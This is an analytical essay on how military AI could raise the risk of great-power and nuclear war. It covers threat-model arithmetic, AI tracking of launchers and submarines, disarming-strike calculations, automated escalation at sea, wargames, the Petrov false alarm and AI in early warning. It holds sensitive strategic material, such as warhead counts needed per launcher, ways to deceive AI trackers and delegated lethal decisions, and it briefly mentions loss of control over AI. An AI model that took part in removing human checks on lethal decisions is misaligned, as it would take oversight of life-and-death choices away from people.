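Smaller wars also serve as testing grounds for military AI. Russian Lancet drones carry Nvidia chips to recognise targets in the last phase of flight, and Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they call a resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, which gives defenders an advantage that should discourage aggression.

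The paper also considers catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI systems. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, which they calculate as attempts multiplied by success rate and severity. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though so far the know-how that has spread from war zones is human skill, not AI. They give no formula for loss of control, their most speculative case, because it would give false precision.

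### A worked example

Kempkey and colleagues write Model A as a conditional probability, the chance of a great-power war given a smaller war. But the formula also includes the number of smaller wars a year, and only the last three factors belong in the probability for one war. Multiplying those factors by the number of smaller wars a year gives the expected number of great-power wars a year, which is not a probability because it can be greater than one. When this number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of a great-power war that year.

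The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year and great powers take opposite sides in 5% of them, or three. If 2% of those escalate into great-power crises and governments defuse 90% of the crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 60 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.006 a year, or a chance of about 0.6% a year.

Now suppose AI doubles the chance of escalation from 2% to 4% and cuts the chance of de-escalation from 90% to 80%. The result is 2.4% a year, four times the earlier figure. The fall in de-escalation adds as much danger as the rise in escalation, because it doubles the share of crises that governments fail to defuse, from 10% to 20%. When a safeguard nearly always works, a small error in estimating its success rate makes a large difference to the result.

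Over 30 years, the chance of at least one great-power war is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^30, or about 17%, in the calmer case and 1 − (1 − 0.024)^30, or about 52%, in the worse one. This calculation assumes that every year is independent and equally dangerous, but governments may learn from a narrow escape, and AI will change over that time.

Kempkey and colleagues collect historical data for these inputs, but none of it measures quite the right thing.

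| Input | Invented value | Nearest data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller wars | 60 a year | 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since 1946 | Many are of little interest to great powers, and a long war counts again each year |
| Great-power involvement | 5% | Allies acted on 23–30% of all treaty obligations, or about 75% of specific military commitments | Whether great powers end up on opposite sides |
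| Escalation | 2% | Great powers' commitments to defend an ally failed to deter its adversary in 41.4% of 58 cases | Whether the great powers then fought each other |
| De-escalation | 90% | No direct war between the superpowers in dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts | How many of those conflicts came close |

The escalation figure is the easiest to misuse. Replacing 2% with 41.4% in the calmer case raises the risk to about 12% a year and makes a great-power war within 30 years almost certain, but only because it treats an attack on an ally as a war between great powers.

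Kempkey and colleagues draw on the Cold War record, the most relevant evidence, to argue that the superpowers avoided war by managing a high risk. Direct communication helped, as did having hours to decide, proxies they could keep at a distance and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. AI could weaken all of these. As evidence of that risk, they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. But proxy wars did not cause those alarms, and people correctly dismissed every one, so the alarms could equally be evidence that the checks were robust.

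The historical record alone cannot show which estimate is right. Suppose there were 50 proxy wars with the superpowers on opposite sides. Under the lower estimate, each has a 0.2% chance of becoming a superpower war, and there is about a 90% chance that none do. Under the higher estimate, each has a 0.8% chance, and there is still about a 67% chance that none do. A record without such a war is therefore unsurprising under either estimate, although the risk per proxy war is four times as high under one as under the other. Whether the record is clean also depends on whether China counts as a great power in 1950, because Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea.

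### Where such models go wrong

Threat models most often omit the baseline, which is the risk that would remain without AI (0.6% a year in the worked example). Kempkey and colleagues' question makes the baseline easy to overlook, because removing smaller wars from the world is a different comparison from removing AI from those wars. They acknowledge that AI mostly intensifies old routes to great-power war and is essential only to the testing-ground pathway.

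Double counting happens when one cause enters a model in several places. Suppose a study found that faster decisions double the share of crises that end in fighting. An analyst who entered this doubling under escalation and again under de-escalation would get a fourfold increase, when the study supports only a twofold one. Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of AI capabilities appears in both their great-power and terrorism pathways, so treating those as separate risks counts the same trend twice. They also note the opposite danger, that pathways may reinforce each other and add up to more than the separate estimates suggest, but they model neither effect.

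Multiplying probabilities along a chain of events is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Analysts often use general averages instead, which assumes that the steps are independent. For example, half of all proxy wars might be calm, with a 1% chance of escalation and a 2% chance that de-escalation fails. In the other half, communications might have broken down, raising the chances to 3% and 18%. The averages are still 2% and 10%, as in the calmer case above, and their product is 0.2%. The correct figure is 0.28%, because the wars more likely to escalate are also harder to stop. Dependence can also reduce the risk, for instance if great powers take more care to restrain a proxy when they are more deeply involved.

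Military planners often assume a worst-case adversary. This makes sense for some purposes, such as designing a fleet, because one that can survive a clever enemy can also survive a less capable one. The RAND report summarised by Homeland Security News Wire advises the United States to base its spending on the assumption that its enemies will be sophisticated and adaptive. But worst-case assumptions are a poor way to estimate probabilities. If an analyst sets each of four independent inputs to a value that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded in severity, the chance that all four turn out at least that bad is one in 10,000.

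Adversaries also differ. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists a state's type of government, the likelihood of accidents and the pace of technical progress among the assumptions that could change AI's effect. A threat model with one generic adversary leaves out most of this variation.

The last fault is to mistake the direction of an effect for its size. Kempkey and colleagues warn against this. They borrow a scale from British intelligence on which "likely" means a chance of 55 to 75%, but they apply it to whether an input will rise, not how far. If the chance of escalation rose from 2% to 2.01%, a judgement that it was likely to rise would be correct, even though the risk had barely changed. They also describe several of their judgements on great-power war as "somewhat likely", a term that is not on the scale.

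Analysts sometimes disagree even about whether AI would undermine or preserve deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear that superintelligent AI could create a temporary opportunity for a disarming strike with Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", helping armies deceive each other and so preserving deterrence.

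Even if AI is as likely to lower the risk of nuclear war as to raise it, the average risk can still go up. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts from the rough assumption that AI is equally likely to cut the risk tenfold or raise it tenfold. If the risk is 0.6% a year, it would become either 0.06% or 6%. The average of these is about 3%, five times the original, because a small risk can rise by much more than it can fall. But this result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If AI could only halve or double the risk, the average would be 0.75%.

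Kempkey and colleagues partly share the fault they describe. They set out to test the hypothesis that smaller wars are much less important than great-power war, which is a claim about size, but nearly all their evidence is about direction. They still find the hypothesis "poorly supported" for great-power war and terrorism, call none of their pathways negligible, and want the burden of argument to shift to the hypothesis's defenders. Their method supports only their more modest conclusion, that the question is open. To go further, they would need to estimate how far each input moves and compare the result with an estimate of the risk of great-power war.

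## Whether AI could expose nuclear forces to a first strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that an enemy cannot reliably find. Missile silos never move, and accurate warheads made them vulnerable long ago. The United States, Russia and China therefore put part of their arsenals on submarines, and Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that drive from one hiding place to another. An attacker that could find all of these submarines and trucks might be able to carry out what strategists call a disarming first strike, destroying a rival's entire arsenal before the rival could retaliate.

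The argument that AI could lead to nuclear war in this way has four premises:

1. AI finds nearly all of a state's mobile launchers and missile submarines.
2. The finding is fast and complete enough for an attacker to destroy them before they fire.
3. The threatened state believes this.
4. It responds dangerously, by preparing to launch on warning of an attack, dispersing its weapons or striking first.

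People who make this argument may be thinking of different ways a war could start. The stronger side could launch a calculated attack, which is likely to succeed only if the tracking works. A war could also begin because the weaker side panics, which could happen if its leaders believe the tracking works, even if it doesn't.

### Launchers on land

AI is well suited to finding a launcher because the task is to pick out one vehicle from an enormous amount of data. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 how this might work. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China has paraded some of its launchers through Beijing, and software trained on pictures of launchers could search the satellite images for similar vehicles.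 It could then combine each possible sighting with other intelligence to rule out most of the places where the launcher might be.

Drones could watch an area for long periods, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND paper, describes an American project of the late 1980s that tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The AI of that time was not capable enough.

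An attacker that knows exactly where a mobile launcher is must still hit it before it drives away. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, or a quarter of that area after five. Geist and Lohn report RAND estimates that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover one launcher after a ten-minute flight. Better image recognition would not reduce these numbers much. Weapons that could find the launcher again as they approached, as Lancet drones do with their targets in Ukraine, would help more. However, a ballistic missile's warhead arrives far faster than a drone and is much harder to steer.

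An attack with cruise missiles fired from close by would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and with a flight of a few minutes, even conventional warheads might be enough. The attacker would first have to move its forces close to the launchers. Geist and Lohn think this creates an opportunity for arms control, because states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and could verify compliance. Without an agreement, the sudden arrival of these forces in a crisis might convince the other side that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

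Defenders can also hide launchers cheaply by parking them in tunnels or under bridges, covering roads with netting and building decoys. If a state adds 400 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers, an attacker that assigns three warheads to each target needs 1,500 warheads instead of 300. In a war the defender could also attack the satellites, although that would be very provocative.

AI may be easy to fool. At one of the 2017 workshops on which Geist and Lohn based their paper, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on using one neural network to deceive another, disagreed because it thought most machine learning would remain vulnerable to such deception. If that is right, a defender might alter its launchers in ways that seem insignificant to a human analyst but cause the software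 to miss the launchers.

### Submarines at sea

Submarines are harder to find than truck-mounted missile launchers. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

Machine learning could pick out a submarine's faint sound that a human operator would miss. It could also combine sonar data with readings from magnetic sensors, which detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and from satellite radar, which may show a slight wake on the surface. Sensors in a chokepoint, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could raise an alert when a submarine passed through. An uncrewed vehicle could then try to follow it.

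Following a nuclear submarine is difficult because a small underwater vehicle cannot carry enough battery power to keep up with it for the months it stays submerged. The vehicle must also be quiet and report the submarine's position, but radio hardly works underwater and sound carries little data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that monitoring missile submarines would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. It reaches this conclusion even for British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints.

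The most recent technical study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), supports the sceptics. It examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez calls this improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. According to Winter-Levy, Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. An Australian paper, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), is more pessimistic and warns that submarines may be unable to hide from new sensors by the 2050s. This matters because submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea then. But a forecast that far ahead is more speculative than a study of known technologies.

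The danger also differs from country to country. Cote (2019) writes that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on who owns them, who is hunting them and where. American submarines sail straight into open ocean, while Soviet ones had to pass through narrow waters and were noisier. The US Navy was therefore quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

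Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, describe how Russia and China now defend their home waters with sensor networks, backed by aircraft and ships that can attack intruders. A Chinese submarine that stays behind such a network is easier to protect from American forces hunting it. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that underwater technology in general can guard missile submarines as well as threaten them. China also wants to find other countries' submarines. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network from the seabed to space that could make it harder for American submarines to hide in the western Pacific. But those submarines can retreat to other oceans, where China has far fewer sensors.

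### How many weapons would survive

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the attacker's chance per launcher rises to 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% per launcher. The defender can also add launchers. If it has 200, an attacker with a 99% success rate has only a 13% chance of destroying them all.

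These figures change greatly if the failures are correlated, as they probably would be. The same software would search for every launcher, so a trick that worked against it once might work everywhere. In the extreme case, the system has a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely. An average of five launchers still survive, but there is a 95% chance that none survives and a 5% chance that all 100 can fire back.

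A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tracking works well and the attacker destroys each launcher with 99% probability, and a 10% chance that the defender's deception works and that probability drops to 59%. The average number of survivors is still five. The chance that the attacker destroys every launcher is about 33%, far above the 0.6% for independent failures. But if the deception works, about 41 launchers survive.

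Correlation therefore makes a disarming strike more feasible than the simple calculation implies, but also makes failure much worse. The attacker has no good way to learn beforehand whether the strike would succeed, because it cannot rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal. A defender can reduce the correlation by keeping different kinds of weapons, because a flaw that exposes every truck is unlikely to expose submarines as well.

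Even one surviving launcher may be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and a leader who cares about his cities could gain little that would be worth losing several of them. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, thought that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Soviet Union. In the example with a 99% success rate, the attacker faces a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives.

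But if a leader is convinced that the enemy is about to launch anyway, a first strike with a 95% success rate might look like the less terrible option, because he would face an attack by five launchers instead of 100. Missile defence could strengthen this temptation. Winter-Levy reports discussion in the United States of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. A system that could not stop Russia's full arsenal might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

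### What a large lead in AI might change

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today but thinks the main obstacle is cost. He argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford a huge constellation of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines and missile-carrying trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The lagging country would still pay the old price for each new missile.

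Pimpale's cost figures do not quite support a tenfold cut. They come from the accounts of two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, production costs would remain, at 31–51% of the original total. A tenfold cut is possible, but it would also require reducing those production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. He expects AI to reduce them too, because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing.

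Pimpale and Sanchez also disagree about the physics of detecting submarines. Pimpale's argument relies on satellites that detect a submarine's wake or use lasers to find one up to 200 metres below the surface, whereas Sanchez found that space-based sensors offered no real improvement. Pimpale writes that the lasers need clear weather and that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so continuous tracking would depend on underwater drones. Cheaper engineering would let a country build many more of these drones, but they still could not communicate by radio underwater.

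The lagging country would also see the satellites and interceptors being deployed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it would have years to respond, and that many of its best responses, such as netting and faster trucks, are cheap and don't need advanced AI. They are less confident about a sudden leap in AI that outpaced every countermeasure. Deterrence is therefore most at risk if one country makes very rapid advances in AI and can turn them into hardware before its rivals adapt.

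### When the belief in vulnerability is false

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it doesn't work, because leaders act on what they believe about it. They add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that a state still has a reason to fight while it is unsure whether it has lost its deterrent, but may back down once the loss is plain.

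The survivor calculation helps to explain why uncertainty can restrain an attacker and frighten a defender. With a 99% success rate per launcher, the attacker will probably hold back because it faces a 63% chance of retaliation, but that still leaves the defender with a 37% chance of losing every launcher. In practice the defender does not know the success rate, because the attacker keeps its sensors secret. Reassuring technical studies may therefore do little to calm a government that assumes its enemy has information the studies lack.

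Russia's case shows that a state can adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture because it fears a capability its rival may not have. Around the turn of the century, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn write that it changed its plans because it feared American threats to the mobile missiles. Russia invested in the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile that would be unlikely to survive a first strike without active defences, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch it while an attack was still on its way. AI was only part of their broader worry about American targeting and missile defence.

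The Russian case is evidence that a frightened state would move towards launching on warning, which is dangerous because leaders have to decide before they know whether an alarm is real. It is much weaker evidence that such a state would strike first. A weaker state that attacked the United States would leave American submarines untouched and able to retaliate, bringing about the destruction it feared. It would strike first only if it believed that an attack was already coming, or that using a few weapons would shock its enemy into stopping.

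Dispersal is harder to judge. Launchers at their bases are easy targets, so sending them into the countryside makes them safer and reduces the pressure to fire early. But a rival may see trucks leaving their bases as preparation for an attack. Fear of a first strike can also lead states to take harmless or even helpful steps, such as building quieter submarines and better decoys. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that technologies that could make tracking easier might also help states deceive their enemies and communicate with their own forces.

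False beliefs can affect the stronger side too. Horowitz thinks people tend to expect too much of new technology, and that a military that overrates its AI surveillance might take more risks in a crisis. Lalwani doubts a president would accept a claim that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. But a president who half-believed the claim could make harsher demands without intending a first strike.

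Conventional weapons make such pressure more believable, because leaders can threaten to use them without threatening nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-generated targeting plans could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. Its author, Daryl Kimball, writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but one case is too little evidence to judge how often such attacks would lead to nuclear war.

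### Which states would take risks with AI

Horowitz hypothesizes that states take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Such a state gains little from a system that is faster or can patrol longer but is less reliable. A state that expects to lose its weapons in the first hour may accept the danger of an accident, for example by putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers, or by automating part of its launch system.

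If the hypothesis is right, the United States should be cautious about using AI in nuclear operations because it has submarines in the open ocean. It decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber, and Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. This fits the hypothesis, but the Pentagon may simply have more urgent things to do.

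Russia is a harder case because it has an enormous arsenal yet has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Analysts disagree about how close Poseidon is to deployment. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, while Geist and Lohn attribute the torpedo to fear that Russian missiles could not survive an attack or penetrate American defences. Either explanation could be right. But if analysts infer a state's lack of confidence from its risky weapons, and then use that lack of confidence to explain the weapons, no evidence could disprove the hypothesis. They need separate evidence of what Russian leaders believe about their ability to retaliate after a first strike.

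Horowitz does not say how the hypothesis applies to China, and it could support either conclusion. China's submarines have to pass through chokepoints, and Geist and Lohn write that Beijing appears to believe that the United States wants to use AI against its nuclear forces. Both should make automation more tempting. However, in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) describes China's undersea build-up as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. If the build-up makes Chinese leaders more confident that they could retaliate, the hypothesis predicts that they will take fewer risks with AI, which could make a nuclear accident less likely.

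Horowitz thinks North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Both have small arsenals, and the United States has shown interest in tracking the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers. For such states, an uncrewed platform that stays out of port for months might be harder to destroy than a few launchers near known bases. Relying on one would be a gamble but not necessarily a foolish one, which makes these states harder to dissuade.

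Differences between these states may have another cause. Horowitz notes that autocratic leaders often distrust their own officers and may prefer machines for that reason. That distrust would explain American caution and North Korean risk-taking as well as his hypothesis about arsenal security does. China could provide a better test. If its arsenal becomes more secure while its system of government stays the same, Horowitz's hypothesis predicts less interest in automating nuclear forces, whereas distrust of officers gives no reason to expect a change.

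## Escalation at machine speed and the delegation of nuclear decisions

Two states with perfectly secure nuclear forces could still go to war by accident if their automated weapons began fighting each other. Warships have had automatic air-defence modes, similar to that of the Patriot missile system, since at least the 1980s. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects such automation to spread. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described a future in which thousands of drones on each side find and attack moving targets. Human commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the plan but not to intervene in each play.

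Armed forces that distrust autonomous weapons might still use them to avoid being slower than an opponent. If one side's weapons fire within a second and the other's wait a minute for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose ships before it can reply. It therefore automates too, which gives the faster side a reason to remove any human checks it had kept. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Once both sides have automated, their systems react to each other, and the fighting may move too fast for people to stop it.

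Speed matters more for some military tasks than for others. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but a decision to strike an airfield can usually wait an hour because the target doesn't move. Scharre thinks large-scale war at machine speed could be several decades away. He also says people in the US Defense Department still value human judgement highly, because machines make mistakes and enemies are unpredictable.

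### One exchange at sea

Suppose an American and a Chinese naval group are 40 kilometres apart during a future crisis over Taiwan. Each has a crewed destroyer, some uncrewed boats and software with permission to fire. The distances, speeds and rules in this example are invented.

1. Before sailing, commanders set the rules. The American software may shoot down any drone that flies at a vessel and comes within 10 kilometres. The Chinese software may attack any vessel that shoots down a Chinese aircraft. People on both sides have days to choose stricter rules.
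2. A Chinese surveillance drone 20 kilometres from an American uncrewed boat turns towards it to get a clearer picture. At 200 kilometres an hour, the drone will cross the 10-kilometre line in three minutes. Its operator can turn it around if the radio link works, and an American officer can switch the boat's defences to manual.
3. The drone crosses the line and the boat shoots it down. An officer with a veto has a few seconds to use it.
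4. The Chinese destroyer's software launches two missiles at the boat. A Chinese officer can prevent this only if the rules require approval for return fire.
5. The American software tries to intercept the missiles and fires back at the Chinese destroyer. An American officer who controls the return fire can withhold it, and nobody has died yet.
6. An American missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour reaches the destroyer about two and a half minutes later and kills some of the crew. Both governments can now order a ceasefire, but each has to get the order to all its vessels and believe that the other is doing the same.

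The whole exchange takes about six minutes, and the best opportunities to prevent it come before the first shot. The exchange also depends on rules that let software attack ships. The automated modes that Scharre describes on today's warships only shoot down incoming threats, so two such systems would have little left to shoot at after the missiles in the air were gone. Returning fire is rarely as urgent as interception, because a destroyer cannot go far in ten minutes. But a commander who expects the next salvo to sink his ship may not want to wait ten minutes.

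Existing rules for encounters at sea would not help much with the drone's ambiguous turn. Tom Shugart, a CNAS researcher and retired submarine commander, convened a wargame on uncrewed ships and aircraft, Breaking Defense reported. He found that some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty, and others cover only crewed craft.

Political leaders may also refuse to allow such rules of engagement. According to an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, a blockade is China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against one because of the risk of escalation and the opacity of advanced AI. But an invasion would give leaders less time to think than a blockade, and the pressure to automate would be stronger.

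### The comparison with a flash crash

In 2010 automated trading caused the American stock market to lose about a trillion dollars within minutes, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Delegating Destruction*, a paper on automated nuclear threats. People who fear a "flash war" think automated weapons could interact in a similar way. The comparison is useful because rivals write their programs separately and keep them secret, so a navy can test its own software for years without learning how it will behave against the enemy's.

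A war would be harder to stop than a market crash. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too violently, but no higher authority can suspend fighting between two states. The stock market also recovered from its crash, whereas the deaths of a ship's crew would be permanent.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs can place orders all day at almost no cost, but weapons have to travel to their targets, and a ship eventually runs out of missiles. A runaway exchange might destroy two naval groups, but people would still have to decide to send more ships or bomb ports. The flash crash is therefore better evidence that a local battle could start suddenly than that a world war could.

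Each navy could build its own circuit breaker, such as software that needs a new order after firing ten missiles, but this would restrain only one side. An enemy who learned of the limit could send eleven drones, so commanders would be reluctant to accept it without some assurance that the other side had a similar limit.

### What happens in wargames

The best-known evidence for the speed argument comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which is worrying because it would give machines more freedom when a mistake could do the most damage. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

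Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory, and their wargame, like others, cannot show how often such escalation would happen. Neither can a Hoover Institution game that the journalist Joshua Keating describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). That game illustrates how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis over Taiwan escalate uncontrollably, but the designers scripted those events, so they are evidence of what the designers feared.

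In a more controlled test in 2023, CSIS randomly divided 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, into two groups and gave them the same crisis between nuclear-armed rivals. One group knew how advanced the rival's AI was and the other did not. The groups' first responses showed no statistically significant difference, and over 60% of players in each group combined several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

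That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how fast any weapon reacted, and people made every decision for their own side after discussing it. With only 29 players, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The experiment does suggest that merely facing a rival with AI need not make experienced officials reckless early in a crisis. Still, some players worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack.

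Uncrewed weapons may also make people more restrained. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and told each that a hostile state had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and three had lost a plane with four people on board. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If three teams were going to propose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were the three that lost a crew.

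The players' discussions help explain the result. In Lin-Greenberg (2019), *Game of Drones*, one player who had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while another who had lost a crew declared, "The gloves are off!" Real events also fit the pattern of milder responses to drone losses. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

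All of Lin-Greenberg's teams played the American side in a scripted scenario, with no opposing team. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way. Drones may also cause more incidents, because leaders risk less by sending them. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. If drones halved the chance that an incident escalates but tripled the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations would rise by half.

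Lin-Greenberg's findings are compatible with RAND's. His teams had 30 minutes to decide how to respond, and the lost drone was remotely piloted. In the exchange at sea, the Chinese software fires back before any officer can decide that a drone is not worth fighting over. Replacing crews with machines can therefore make a crisis safer, but most of that benefit disappears if software also controls the response.

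### The false alarm of 1983 and the Perimeter system

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in Stanislav Petrov's bunker and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018). A satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly dismissed the warnings as a false alarm.

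Petrov knew the system was new and did not entirely trust it. He also thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar operators, who saw nothing. Scharre says Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but had a feeling that it didn't make sense.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had passed on the warning. It is far from certain that they would have, since they could have learned that the radars showed nothing. But the case is good evidence that people can use knowledge from outside a warning system to catch its errors. The system used no machine learning, so the case cannot show how often AI would fail.

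Scharre argues that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, objected that language models can take context into account and that developers could train them to be cautious. A modern model might well flag five missiles as a strange first strike, but it is harder to be sure that it would do so in an actual crisis, possibly while an enemy was trying to deceive it.

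The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

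Perimeter followed fixed rules and used no machine learning either. It left the final decision to a person, though it is often described as a doomsday machine. A system like this could make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch before they know whether an attack is real. But an earthquake that coincided with a communications failure might look like the conditions Perimeter was built to detect. Schwartz and Horowitz write that some form of Perimeter may still be active.

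### AI in early warning

One argument for using AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. If verification took eight minutes, leaders with a 20-minute window would have 12 minutes left to decide, and leaders with a nine-minute window would have one. If AI cut verification to three minutes, they would have 17 minutes and six minutes respectively.

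Better analysis could also make false alarms rarer. Nuclear forces must always launch when the leader gives a valid order and never launch otherwise, which Scharre calls the "always/never dilemma". Many safeguards against an accidental launch also make an authorised one harder. Scharre thinks AI could improve both kinds of reliability if militaries use it well. The benefit would be smaller against a country with few missiles, because there is less data to process.

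Faster detection helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to check and think. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that AI could instead speed up operations and reduce human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. Many experts RAND consulted also feared that an adversary could hack even a very capable AI or corrupt its training data.

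A further problem is that leaders may put more trust in a more accurate warning system, which can cancel out the benefit of its accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system raises one serious false alarm every ten years and that a real attack comes once in 2,000 years. Over 2,000 years, there will be 200 false alarms and one real one. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, 20 of the 21 alarms will still be false. With a 1% chance of acting on each false alarm, leaders would have launched by mistake twice on average before the improvement. If greater trust in the system raises that chance to 10%, they will still launch by mistake twice on average.

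A military could still use AI in early warning to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, without letting it raise one. This would add a check without removing any. It would also increase the chance of dismissing a real attack, but a state that can retaliate afterwards can accept that risk more easily than one that can't.

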